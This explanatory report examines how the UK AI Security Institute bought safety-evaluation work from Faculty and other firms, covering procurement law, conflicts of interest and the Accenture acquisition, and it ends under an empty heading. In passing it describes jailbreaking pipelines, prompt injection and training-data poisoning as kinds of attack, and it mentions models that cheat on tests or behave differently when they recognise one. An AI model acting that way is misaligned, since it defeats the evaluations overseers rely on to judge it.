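# Government reliance on private firms for AI safety evaluation: capacity, conflicts of interest and accountability

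## Why governments buy AI safety evaluation, and the terms the subject uses

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or whether its safeguards hold. An evaluation might measure how much a chatbot helps a beginner trying to grow a virus, or how easily a hostile user can get around its refusals. Developers (companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) run tests like these on their own products. Since 2023 governments have set up their own bodies to run them. Those bodies buy part of the work from outside suppliers, some of which also sell AI or work for the developers whose models are being tested.

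The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government formed in 2023, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on its research into more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their day.

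The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it may need test results as evidence of whether a developer has obeyed the law. The UK institute, by contrast, has relied on voluntary agreements with developers.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, is the US federal body that tests AI models. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements in August 2024 for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

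### The steps of an evaluation

Safety evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI model to do harm, by what route, and which of the model's abilities would help them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) says that nobody can turn a test score into an estimate of risk without one. Threat modelling requires experts in the relevant field, and often highly sensitive information about methods of attack and the groups that might use them. A government is better placed than a private firm to hold such information. The institute has nevertheless bought help with this step. A notice on Contracts Finder (2024), the UK government's register of contracts, covers work by the AI company Faculty to map the ways of attacking several closed AI systems.

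Designers then turn the threat into a task. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper from the testing firm Pattern Labs, uses the example of vulnerability research, the search for exploitable flaws in software. In its test, a tester first gives the model code that contains such a flaw.

Tasks come in several formats. The quickest is a set of hundreds of automatically scored questions, which *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* (Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen) describes as a common method for fast assessments. In an agent test, the model must use software tools to complete a job with many steps, such as breaking into a target computer to find a "flag" that the testers have put there. Red teaming means having people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. The UK institute's red-teamers are experts who either work through a fixed scenario,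 such as the stages of a particular crime, or pursue an open goal, such as making a lot of money. An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a risky task with and without a model's help. Those without it may have ordinary internet search.

Testers cannot safely try the harmful act, so many tasks are stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on it could do the same for a dangerous virus. Judging whether a given stand-in tracks the danger is a job for biologists or security specialists. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California list the validity of such stand-ins among the core assumptions of AI evaluations, along with a comprehensive threat model and enough effort to draw out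 what the AI can do. They argue that testers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well.

The next step is running the model, and much of it is elicitation, the effort to bring out what the model can do. A model's default answers may understate what a determined user could get from it, so testers reword prompts, give the model tools, train it further on the subject being tested and try to break its safeguards. Too much tuning on the test questions, however, inflates the score.

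The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, has published shared advice on elicitation. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the questions and keeping the rest for the final measurement. Testers also have to watch for models that cheat, for example by looking up answers online, and for models that behave differently when they recognise a test.

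Running the model is also the step that depends most on the developer. The AI Security Institute wants a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the means to switch off other safeguards, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. Developers do not grant everything, and in 2023 they refused to give British officials the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. TIME reported that the two sides then agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and the testers would type no classified information into the models. A supplier can test only what any customer can use, unless it has its own agreement with the developer or gets access through the government's.

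Testers need security measures because they handle unreleased models and working methods for getting harmful material out of them. The UK institute gives each developer and each pre-release test a code name and limits access to named staff. Practice varies elsewhere. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* reports that researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found no common framework for granting or revoking outside evaluators' access.

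Scoring is simple where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* (UK Government BEIS), the UK institute's rules for people who write agent tests, recommends pass or fail as the main score. For open questions, subject experts with scarce knowledge write a rubric setting out what a good answer must contain. A second AI model then grades the answers against the rubric, which mostly doesn't require that knowledge, and someone has to compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

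The last step is to judge whether the results are bad enough to change what a developer or a government does. In 2024 the UK institute aimed to define beforehand which results would cross a threshold, and it interprets scores by comparing models with people and with earlier models. A good result does not prove that a model is safe because, as Irving told TIME, the science is too weak to rule out all risks. The International Network left red teaming, uplift studies and the interpretation of results out of its 2026 guide for outside evaluators. Its shared advice therefore covers the parts of the work that are easiest to automate, but gives buyers little help with the parts that depend on expert opinion.

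### Why governments buy

Britain started with almost no one who could do this work. The technology investor Ian Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) that DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher when he became the Taskforce's chair in June 2023. The government was due to host an international AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. DSIT gave Faculty a direct award, a public contract made without competition, which ran from 5 September to 3 November. The dates suggest haste, although the reason given on Contracts Finder (2023) is a "unique capability". In a later notice, *AI Strategic Business Partner*, the UK institute explicitly sought a supplier "with an emphasis on flexibility and pace". It also wanted to stimulate a wider market in safety research, which would be a reason to buy even if it could hire everyone it needed.

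Low pay makes it persistently hard for governments to recruit AI researchers. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's *second progress report* (2023). The appeal to mission had some success, and within seven weeks the research team's combined experience of frontier AI had grown from 50 years to 150.

Hiring rules add to the problem. Departments told the National Audit Office (NAO), the UK's public spending auditor, that pay limits and intermittent hiring restrictions kept them from recruiting and retaining skilled staff, and that they sometimes filled the gaps with consultants. The NAO's *Lessons learned* (2025) also reports that in January 2023 the Cabinet Office closed the Government Consulting Hub, an in-house alternative to private consultants, as part of an effort to cut civil service numbers. The hub had 70 to 100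 staff. The NAO was looking at government in general, so this is evidence about the conditions in which the UK institute recruits, not about any AI contract.

Some specialist knowledge is rare in any civil service. The Taskforce brought in Trail of Bits, a cyber security firm, to study risks that involve both hacking and frontier AI, and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Departments may not want to employ such specialists permanently if they need them only occasionally.

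Demand for testing also comes in bursts, because it follows developers' release dates. Under the plan the AI Security Institute described in 2024, automated tests would produce a report within one to two weeks. If the results were worrying, testers would spend another week or two on manual work. Serious cases would then go to full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several weeks more. A permanent team large enough for the busiest month might have too little to do in a quiet one. This is a weaker reason to hire consultants than it seems, because departments and consultancies both told the National Audit Office that consultants add more value when they solve a specific problem with expertise the civil service lacks than when they work as temporary staff in busy periods.

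The auditor advises departments to start by assuming that their own staff are the best use of money. Of the 48 officials who answered its survey, 86 per cent considered consultants valuable, but the respondents worked in commercial teams or were responsible for hiring consultants, so they were judging their own purchases.

### Who sells evaluations

Some consultancies, such as Faculty, also sell AI. Digital Marketplace's *Faculty Frontier*, a listing in the government's online catalogue for public buyers, describes Frontier, a product that forecasts demand and helps public services allocate staff and equipment. Such firms have experience of deploying AI. They also earn more when organisations adopt it, and they may want developers as clients or partners, so an alarming test result could lose them business elsewhere.

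Specialist testing firms such as Pattern Labs and Trail of Bits are paid to find faults. They have less reason to understate a danger and may have some reason to exaggerate it, since worried clients order more tests. But developers are likely customers for the same skills, and staff move between developers and testing firms. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce, had earlier led the safety evaluation of the Codex model at OpenAI.

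Non-profit evaluators have no shareholders, but they depend on donors or grants for funding and on developers for access to their systems. ARC Evals, now METR, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release when it became a partner of the Taskforce. A developer that dislikes a report can be slower to grant access next time. Public bodies without legal powers face the same pressure. Irving told TIME that the UK institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies.

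Universities supply governments with people more often than with finished tests. For example, Yarin Gal became the Taskforce's research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Academics advance by publishing, which can conflict with the need to keep test questions and unreleased models secret. Some of their departments also take research money from developers.

### Conflicts of interest and the intelligent customer

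A firm has an organisational conflict of interest when its other business gives it a reason to favour an outcome, or an unfair advantage, in its work for government. American contract lawyers distinguish three kinds. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* explains that these developed through case law. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) formally defines all three in a proposed rule that the US government has not adopted.

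Impaired objectivity means that a firm, or a company linked to it, has a financial or other interest that could keep it from giving impartial advice. A firm has this conflict if it tests a model for the government while the model's developer pays it for other work. The Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, ruled on a close parallel in 2004. The US Navy had hired a company to assess undersea warfare systems, some of which the company or its competitors had made. The office considered this a "classic example", according to Crowell & Moring's *GAO Finds "Classic Example" Of Impaired Objectivity OCI* (2004). Assessing competitors' products also creates a conflict because a tester can gain by marking them down.

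Unequal access to information means a firm has information from the government that other bidders lack and that may help it win a contract. A supplier might see the UK institute's unpublished threat models while working on one contract, then use them to write a better bid for the next. Experience from earlier government work does not by itself count as unfair.

Biased ground rules arise when a firm has influenced the requirements or selection criteria for a contract it could later win. If a company helped a government write the standard for biological uplift studies and then bid to run them, it might have shaped the standard around its own methods, intentionally or not.

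The definitions of unequal access and biased ground rules protect rival bidders. They do not directly cover a risk specific to testing, that a supplier who knows the government's secret questions might also advise the developer whose model has to answer them. A model trained on those questions would score differently from one that had never seen them, and the results could mislead the government even if every bidder had competed on equal terms.

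An intelligent customer is a buyer with enough in-house expertise to specify, supervise and judge what it buys. Under the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a nuclear site operator needs this expertise because it remains accountable for safety even when contractors do the work.

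## What the UK institute bought from Faculty, 2023 to 2025

Faculty began working for the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and continued after the Taskforce became the UK institute. DSIT bought the services and published prices for three contracts, which add up to £1,840,430. It also released an order form dated 20 December 2024 for a fourth job, but blacked out the price.

| Date | Subject | Price | Award route |
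|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | AI safety research for the Taskforce, based on a "unique capability" | £487,325 | Direct award |
| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | Multimodal models, jailbreaking, biological data and spear-phishing | £1,054,475 | Direct award |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | Mapping the safeguards of closed AI systems and the ways of attacking them | £298,630 | Tender through a dynamic purchasing system |
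| Order form of 20 December 2024, for three months with an option of three more | Blacked out | Blacked out | Order through a dynamic purchasing system; unclear whether other firms could bid |

Contracts Finder has two entries for the £298,630 contract, and counting both would overstate the total as £2,139,060. DSIT published both on 13 November 2024, with the same tender number, award date, start date and end date. The earlier entry, DSIT (2024), is labelled as replaced by a newer one that day. The newer entry, which also appears on a procurement website as DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024), came with an order form for a single job at £298,630. In the newer entry, DSIT described the work more fully and raised the top of the value range from £600,000 to £900,000. It gave no reason for the higher figure, and the contract price stayed the same.

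A parliamentary answer raises a bigger doubt about the total. In March 2025 an MP asked DSIT to publish its November 2024 contract with Faculty and to state its value. The minister Feryal Clark (2025) replied in *Faculty* with a start date of February 2024 and a value of £2,344,378. Neither matches the November contract or anything else in the table. The answer doesn't mention the institute, so Clark may have meant a contract for another part of DSIT. If that contract was for the institute, the known total would be £4,184,808.

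The institute made no publicly known awards to Faculty after December 2024. Faculty won other government work in 2025, such as a £1.5 million contract that Contracts Finder (2025) lists under "EU Reset".

### What the work covered

DSIT revealed almost nothing about the first contract. Its award notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, describes the contract only in a line about "a unique capability Faculty have", without naming the capability.

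DSIT listed four subjects for the second contract: multimodal models, a "jailbreaking pipeline", spear-phishing and "bio data obfuscation". The notice is on Find a Tender, the government's register of larger contracts, under the name of the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy (2024). Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. Jailbreaking means getting a model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse, and the pipeline is presumably software that produces and tests many such attempts. Spear-phishing is fraud by messages written for one particular victim, which a language model could produce cheaply and in bulk. DSIT did not explain "bio data obfuscation", which is harder to interpret. It might mean disguising biological data so that a dangerous request gets past a model's filters, or hiding dangerous data from the model.

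The third contract has the fullest description. DSIT wanted a partner for the institute's Safeguards team, which studies how well the defences of AI systems withstand attack. The partner would examine selected systems whose developers keep the code and weights private. It would map where and how an attacker might reach each system and what defences were in place, and the institute would use this information in its threat models. DSIT expected the supplier to be "a significant strategic collaborator" of the team. The order form, DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), lists Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa as Faculty's subcontractors.

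This meant Faculty did the first step of a safety evaluation. If its map left out a method of attack, the institute might never test for it, and nobody reading the later test scores would notice. The institute's own researchers could catch the omission only if they knew the subject well enough to check the map.

### Why DSIT held no competition in 2023 and January 2024

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015, which governed purchases of this size at the time, normally required a department to advertise a contract and let firms compete for it. Regulation 32 allowed exceptions, including one for when "competition is absent for technical reasons". DSIT used that exception for the first two contracts and gave the same explanation each time: "The services can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons."

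Under the regulations, a department could rely on technical reasons only if no reasonable alternative or substitute existed and the department had not caused the lack of competition itself by defining its needs too narrowly. The EU directive on which Britain had based the regulations gave examples of such reasons, such as know-how or tools that only one firm had, and called for a rigorous justification in each case.

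DSIT's published explanation gives its conclusion without the reasoning. DSIT may have had good reasons, but the regulations required it only to record its justification in a written report, not to publish that report. Outsiders know which exception DSIT used but cannot judge whether Faculty's work met the conditions.

Regulation 32 had a separate exception for extreme urgency, but it applied only when the buyer had not caused the events behind the urgency and could not have foreseen them. The government had chosen to hold the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, so DSIT would have struggled to use that exception for work in the two months before it.

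DSIT used the same sentence for other suppliers, changing only the name. Two days after publishing the second Faculty award, DSIT (2024) stated that only FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation, could supply a set of biology evaluations, again "owing to technical reasons". On 23 January it made the same claim for the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024). Each claim may have been correct, but the shared wording gives no information specific to any of the three firms.

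The claim is hardest to accept for the £1,054,475 contract, because that contract covered four different subjects. Faculty would have had to be the only possible supplier for all of them, or DSIT would have needed a strong reason to buy them together. Other organisations with relevant skills were already working with the Taskforce, which had 11 partners by the end of October 2023, including the security firm Trail of Bits. Faculty's staff had just spent two months on the Taskforce's research and could presumably start quickly, but Faculty gained that advantage from a contract for which no one else could bid.

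DSIT has publicly defended its dealings with Faculty in general terms. In a statement to Parliament about the unidentified contract of February 2024, Clark said that officials had followed Cabinet Office rules and that ministers had played no part. The statement did not address whether other firms could have done the work.

Competitors also had no chance to object before the second contract began. According to the Contracts Finder entry (DSIT, 2024), Faculty started work on 11 January, but DSIT didn't announce the award until 16 January.

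### What the Procurement Act changed

The Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025. It kept the exception that allows a direct award to a sole supplier if no reasonable alternative exists. The main change is that a department must now publish a transparency notice, stating its intention and justification, before it makes a direct award. In most cases it must also wait at least eight working days between publishing the award and signing the contract, which gives rival firms time to challenge the decision.

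The institute has made direct awards under the new rules, including one announced in April 2025 for the next International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research on AI risks that the institute helps to run. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) explains that the institute needed an organisation that could recruit, employ and pay the report's contributors, and notes that Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, had helped to produce the two earlier editions. Readers can at least see DSIT's argument, even if they think other organisations could have done the job.

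In a more recent case, which followed the new order of events, DSIT (2026) published a transparency notice on 16 June 2026 for a short contract with Avella Security, which was already providing security support to the institute. The award notice followed on 22 June and the details of the contract on 6 July. Competitors had only six days to react between the first two notices, but this is better than learning of a contract after the work has started.

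The new rules might not apply to another order like Faculty's last two. Departments can still buy through purchasing systems set up under the 2015 regulations, which continue to cover those orders. The institute bought this way in August 2025, when it hired a firm to recruit people for its studies. The notice, Find Tender's *AI Security Institute*, uses the old form.

### The competitions of 2024

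By the middle of 2024 the institute was inviting bids for work much like Faculty's. The closest match was a contract to develop new attacks on frontier AI systems and defences against them, including code for the attacks and sets of harmful requests that a model ought to refuse. Bidding closed on 6 June, and DSIT awarded the contract to Pattern Labs in September for £459,875 (DSIT, 2024). The work overlaps with the jailbreaking part of the contract that DSIT had given to Faculty in January on the ground that no other firm could do it. The Pattern Labs award shows that a different supplier could do closely related work within the year, although the market may have grown in between and DSIT may have needed something more specific in January.

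Competition was possible in biology and chemistry too, where Deloitte won two contracts against other bidders. Four suppliers bid for the first, a £400,000 contract to build automated tests of what models know about the two subjects, according to *AI Safety Institute* (2024) by DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing team that DSIT shared with the energy department (DESNZ). Three bid for the second, worth £950,000, according to the same team's *AISI ChemBio* (2025).

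Faculty's own £298,630 contract came through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers that any qualified firm can join. Contracts Finder uses the same label for this route whether the buyer holds "a mini-competition" or makes a direct purchase, but other evidence suggests that DSIT held a competition. The regulations required buyers to invite bids from all suppliers in the relevant category. DSIT set a deadline of noon on 16 September 2024, and the order form makes Faculty's tender part of the contract. DSIT has not published the number of bids, so Faculty may have been the only bidder.

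The later contracts also cost much less per week. The first cost about £57,000 a week, the second about £81,000 and the third about £15,000. Pattern Labs' contract cost between £12,000 and £18,000 a week, depending on whether the price covers the initial six months or the full nine. Competition may have lowered the prices, but it is impossible to tell from these figures because DSIT has not published how many people worked on each contract, and differences in team size could also explain the gap.

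### The order form of December 2024

The last known order is separate from the £298,630 contract, which was still running when DSIT issued the new order. Its form uses the same government template, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), but sets an initial period of three months, compared with five in the earlier form, and names no subcontractors. Unlike the earlier form, it does not incorporate a tender from Faculty, so it is unclear whether Faculty had to compete for the work.

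Its one special term gives the institute ownership of the intellectual property Faculty develops under the contract, and gives Faculty a perpetual licence to use it. Faculty must tell the institute before reusing any of it, and the institute can refuse "with reasonable justification". The standard terms for this purchasing system also give ownership to the buyer, but they let the supplier use the new material only to carry out the contract. The earlier form has no special terms, so this stricter rule applied to Faculty's map of attacks and safeguards.

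Suppose that, under the December order, Faculty wrote a program to test whether a model can resist jailbreaking, and later wanted to use it for a private client. Faculty would have to notify the institute, which could object that the program would reveal how the government tests models. That seems a reasonable justification, particularly if the client was a developer whose models the institute planned to test. But the clause does not define "reasonable", set a deadline for a reply, or explicitly require Faculty to name the client. The protection also depends on Faculty reporting its plans, because the institute would have little chance of spotting its own code in another company's private work. The institute's ownership of the code also would not stop Faculty's staff from applying what they learned while writing it.

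Under such a licence, a supplier may charge less because it can reuse its work, and reuse would serve the institute's aim of a wider market. It could also help other organisations find faults in their models. But wider use of a test makes it more likely that developers will train their models on it. The right to refuse lets the institute weigh the benefit against the risk case by case, but only if someone there understands the material well enough to judge each request.

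The form requires weekly progress reports and weekly meetings, which is often enough for the institute's staff to influence the work as it develops, if those attending can follow the technical details. DSIT pays monthly in arrears, using a rate card that lists prices for the supplier's staff. It has no right to service credits, which are price cuts when the supplier misses agreed standards.

Faculty pays for compute, the processing power needed to run the models, up to a fixed amount, and DSIT reimburses anything above that. Faculty must make reasonable efforts to warn DSIT if costs are likely to exceed the fixed amount, but the form does not cap what DSIT might then owe. This may be sensible for experiments whose needs are hard to predict, but it means that even the hidden price might not be the final cost to the public.

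### What DSIT blacked out

DSIT removed the subject of the order, its reference number, its start and end dates, the price, the compute limit and the names of the staff. It cited the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for commercial interests (section 43) and personal information (section 40).

Some of these redactions make little sense. DSIT used the exemption for personal information to hide Faculty's address and company registration number, which it had printed in the earlier form. It used the same exemption to hide the contract dates, which are not personal information. It hid the purchasing system's reference number, RM6200, for commercial reasons but left it at the foot of every page.

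The form lists only Faculty's fee as commercially sensitive, yet DSIT cited commercial interests when it blacked out the subject of the work. Security could be a good reason to keep the subject of a safety evaluation secret, but the Act has a separate exemption for national security, which DSIT did not cite.

DSIT was more open about similar work by Pattern Labs. The news site PublicTechnology quoted that contract at length. The text lists kinds of attack that Pattern Labs might study, such as hiding instructions in material that a model reads or corrupting its training data, and names systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta as targets. If DSIT could release that much about this contract, it could probably have released at least a general description of Faculty's.

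### Errors in the notices

The notices for the second contract contain several mistakes. Find a Tender gives the contract's price, "1054475", as its title. The named buyer is the Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished in February 2023. Contracts Finder classes the research as "Works", a term procurement law uses for construction. It also gives the award date as 1 January 2024, a public holiday.

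Find a Tender dates the same contract to 16 January, five days after the work began. That is probably the day an official filled in the form. The notices for FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific also give their publication date as the contract date. Neither register, therefore, reliably shows when DSIT decided on the second Faculty contract.

DSIT also contradicted itself on whether Faculty is a small or medium-sized enterprise, which generally means having fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover. It answered "No" for the first contract. On 16 January 2024 it answered "Yes" on Find a Tender and "No" on Contracts Finder for the same contract, a difference that growth at Faculty cannot explain. An October 2024 entry for an education project on Contracts Finder (2024) has "Yes", and the institute's entries the following month have "No". FutureHouse's entries have the same mismatch, with "Yes"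 on Find a Tender and "No" in DSIT (2024) on Contracts Finder, which suggests that officials were copying answers from an earlier form. The two registers would therefore give different totals for the institute's spending with small firms.

The direct-award notices contain another, less important apparent contradiction. Both have a ticked box stating that the purchase "falls outside the scope" of the regulations, followed by an explanation based on those same regulations. DSIT would not have needed an exception if the contracts had been outside the rules. But the same box is ticked on the notice for Deloitte's £400,000 contract, which attracted four bids, so the tick is better evidence of how officials used the form than of the legal basis for hiring Faculty.

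### What is known of the results

Faculty's work under the first contract probably contributed to the AI Safety Summit. The contract ended on 3 November 2023, the day after the Summit closed. A few days earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce had announced that it would use the Summit's opening day to present the first results of research with its partners. It planned ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Faculty was one of the partners, but the Taskforce did not say which partners had worked on each demonstration.

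The second contract ended on 11 April 2024. That month the institute tested several publicly available models, and in May it published the main results. It said the tests covered four areas: safeguards, cyber security, chemistry and biology, and the ability of models to act on their own. A jailbreaking pipeline would have been useful for testing safeguards, but the institute described the exercise as its own, and the only evidence of a link to Faculty is the dates and the similarity of the subjects. It is even less clear whether the institute used the work on spear-phishing, multimodal models and biological data.

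The map of attacks and safeguards was meant for the institute's internal threat models, so it may never have had a public version. AISI has said that it cannot release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material", which would clearly include a list of working attacks on commercial AI systems. But DSIT could, without helping an attacker, publish basic facts about the contract, such as whether Faculty delivered everything it had promised and whether the institute's researchers found the work good enough to use.

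## Faculty's other clients, its sale to Accenture and the work for Anthropic

The institute was a small customer for Faculty. The three contracts with known prices were worth a total of £1.84 million between September 2023 and March 2025, while Faculty's total sales were about £32 million in the year to March 2024 alone. Faculty's other clients included two of the developers whose models the institute tests.

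### Faculty's business while it worked for the institute

Faculty's closest commercial link was with OpenAI. Jolly (2025) reported in the Guardian article *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech* that Faculty did not develop models itself but concentrated on reselling other companies' models, "notably from OpenAI", and advising government and industry on how to use them. If the institute had found an OpenAI model unusually easy to misuse, some of Faculty's customers might have delayed their projects or switched to a supplier with a different model. It is not publicly known how much of Faculty's income depended on OpenAI.

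Faculty also did safety testing for OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2024 it did pre-release testing of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. The institute and its American counterpart also jointly tested o1 before its release. Nothing public indicates that Faculty contributed to that test, but it began its third contract with the institute in November 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI released the full version of o1. It was therefore working for the government's testers and for the developer at about the same time.

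The Guardian's main subject was defence. Hadean, a British start-up, had announced that it was working with Faculty on "subject identification, tracking object movement" and drones that fly in autonomous swarms, according to the Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. Army Recognition's *How UK Government Relies on Private Sector to Develop AI Technologies* lists "target identification" as part of the same partnership, which sounds more like work on weapons. The Guardian understood that the work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Faculty, citing confidentiality agreements, would not tell the newspaper whether it worked on drones that could use lethal force.

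Other parts of government bought far more from Faculty than the institute did. The Morning Star put its public contracts at £26.6 million at least, with customers including the NHS and the departments for health, education and culture. That total covers several years, so it can't be compared with one year's sales, but government was clearly a large source of income. Faculty also had a personal connection to government through Dominic Cummings, who knew its work from the Vote Leave campaign and gave it government work during the pandemic while he was Boris Johnson's adviser. Jolly reported that Cummings also included Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, in meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel.

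Faculty also had a member of its staff placed in DSIT. Departments often borrow specialists from companies, and how much a placement matters depends on the job. Someone working on AI policy or purchasing could see or influence the institute's plans, while someone building forecasting software for one team may learn nothing about the institute.

The Guardian had a small financial interest in Faculty through its owner, the Scott Trust, which held a minority stake via the investment fund Mercuri VC. The Times of Chitral's *Concerns Raised Over Faculty AI's Work with Defense Industry* (2025) repeated this disclosure. Critical coverage could only have lowered the value of the stake, so the link gives little reason to doubt the Guardian's report.

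### What Faculty and the government replied

Faculty told the Guardian that governments and developers trusted it because it had worked on AI safety for a decade. On defence, it cited its internal ethics policies and said it followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. This response addressed the concern about drones better than the concern about testing, because even an expert and ethical company can lose money if a product it resells gets a bad result.

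The government had previously defended Faculty more directly, saying it had no conflict because it did not develop a model of its own. This argument has some force, because a developer testing its competitors' models for the government would have an obvious reason to mark them down, and Faculty did not. But a firm that sells services based on other companies' models can also have an interest in how those models perform in tests. When the Guardian asked about Faculty in January 2025, DSIT declined to discuss individual commercial contracts.

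Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, told the newspaper that firms with as many AI interests as Faculty had questions to answer about how they kept their advice to the institute unbiased and how they avoided using what they learned there in the rest of their business. Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected to one company acting as both poacher and gamekeeper. Neither alleged that Faculty had distorted a test.

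### Rules for people and rules for firms

The government treated individuals more strictly. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce and then the institute, had to sell holdings in AI companies because of the post. He also sold his stake in Faculty, which was winning contracts from the body he chaired.

Faculty kept its business with OpenAI throughout. An investor can sell shares in a few weeks and then do the public job without a financial interest, but a consultancy that gave up its work with AI developers would lose much of its income and some of the experience that made it worth hiring. The practical remedies for a firm are therefore weaker. The buyer can ask it to disclose its clients, keep separate teams for government and commercial work, or avoid testing models that it sells. DSIT has not said publicly whether it asked Faculty to do any of this.

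The difference between Hogarth and Faculty also reflects how procurement law defines a conflict of interest. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 governed all four of Faculty's known jobs for the institute. Regulation 24 required departments to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest, but it mainly covered people on the buyer's side who ran a purchase or could influence its outcome, such as an official with shares in Faculty.

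Regulation 58 addressed conflicted testers more directly. It let a department treat a bidder as lacking the necessary professional ability if the bidder had conflicting interests that might harm its performance of the contract. DSIT could have asked whether reselling OpenAI's models might harm Faculty's testing of them, but it had no duty to ask or to publish the answer if it did.

The Procurement Act 2023 created more formal checks for later purchases:

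- Section 81 requires a public buyer to take all reasonable steps to identify conflicts and potential conflicts, and to keep them under review.
- Section 82 requires it to take reasonable steps to stop a conflict from giving any supplier an unfair advantage or disadvantage. If the buyer cannot remove an unfair advantage, or the supplier refuses to take the steps it asks for, it must exclude that supplier.
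- Section 83 requires a written conflicts assessment before the buyer publishes a tender notice or a transparency notice. The assessment lists the conflicts and what the buyer has done about them. Later notices must confirm that the buyer has prepared and revised it.

These duties still concern the purchase more than the work. Under section 81, a conflict exists when a minister, or a person acting for the buyer, has a personal, professional or financial interest in the procurement. That includes a consultant who acts for the institute by helping to write a tender, but a company that tests a model for the institute and resells the same model to businesses would not have a conflict simply for doing so. The Act also does not require departments to publish their assessments, so even if a department complies fully, outsiders may see only a line in a notice confirming that an assessment exists.

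The contract gave DSIT more scope to act on conflicts of interest. Faculty's third and fourth jobs came through a purchasing system run by the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency. The system's standard terms define a conflict of interest as a conflict, in the buyer's reasonable opinion, between the supplier's own financial or personal duties and its duties to the buyer. The supplier must avoid actual and potential conflicts and promptly report any that arise or that it expects. The buyer can respond by ending the contract immediately or taking any other steps it thinks necessary. The definition is broad enough for DSIT to treat Faculty's sales of OpenAI's models as a conflict.

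In its Supplier Code of Conduct, the government also expects suppliers to deal with perceived conflicts as well as real ones. It warns them against using influence gained through one contract to disadvantage other firms.

DSIT does not appear to have published any assessment of Faculty's conflicts of interest, or any notice that Faculty gave it under the standard terms. The minister Feryal Clark assured Parliament that officials had followed the rules when choosing the supplier, but her assurance did not cover what Faculty had declared about its clients.

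### Whether Faculty still works for the institute

Faculty was still working for the institute in January 2025, when the Guardian published its report. The last known order, from December 2024, could run for six months at most, so it probably ended by the summer of 2025.

Faculty has probably stopped working directly for the institute, since there is no later award on record. The evidence is not conclusive, because Faculty could be a subcontractor to another supplier, and DSIT has published some of its notices late or with important facts removed. DSIT could easily confirm whether Faculty still works for the institute.

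Faculty's duty to tell the institute before reusing intellectual property from the December 2024 order probably outlasts the work, because its licence to reuse that property is perpetual. The duty became more important in 2026, when Faculty gained a new owner and a much bigger job at one of the developers.

### The sale to Accenture

Accenture, a consulting company with annual revenue of about $70 billion, announced in January 2026 that it would buy Faculty, and completed the purchase in March. It did not disclose the price. Under the plan, Warner, the head of Faculty, which had previously tested AI for the government, would become chief technology officer of Accenture, one of the world's largest sellers of AI services. Accenture also owns Intellera, one of the consultancies that the European Commission hired to help draft its code for AI models.

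The sale gave Faculty an owner with a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and a "dedicated practice built around Claude", Anthropic's family of models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

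Working with both Anthropic and OpenAI makes Accenture less dependent on either one. If it earns similar amounts from both, it might have little reason to favour Claude over ChatGPT in a comparison. This doesn't remove the conflict of interest in judging whether a model is safe enough to release, because Accenture earns more when businesses adopt AI from either company.

### The agreement with Anthropic

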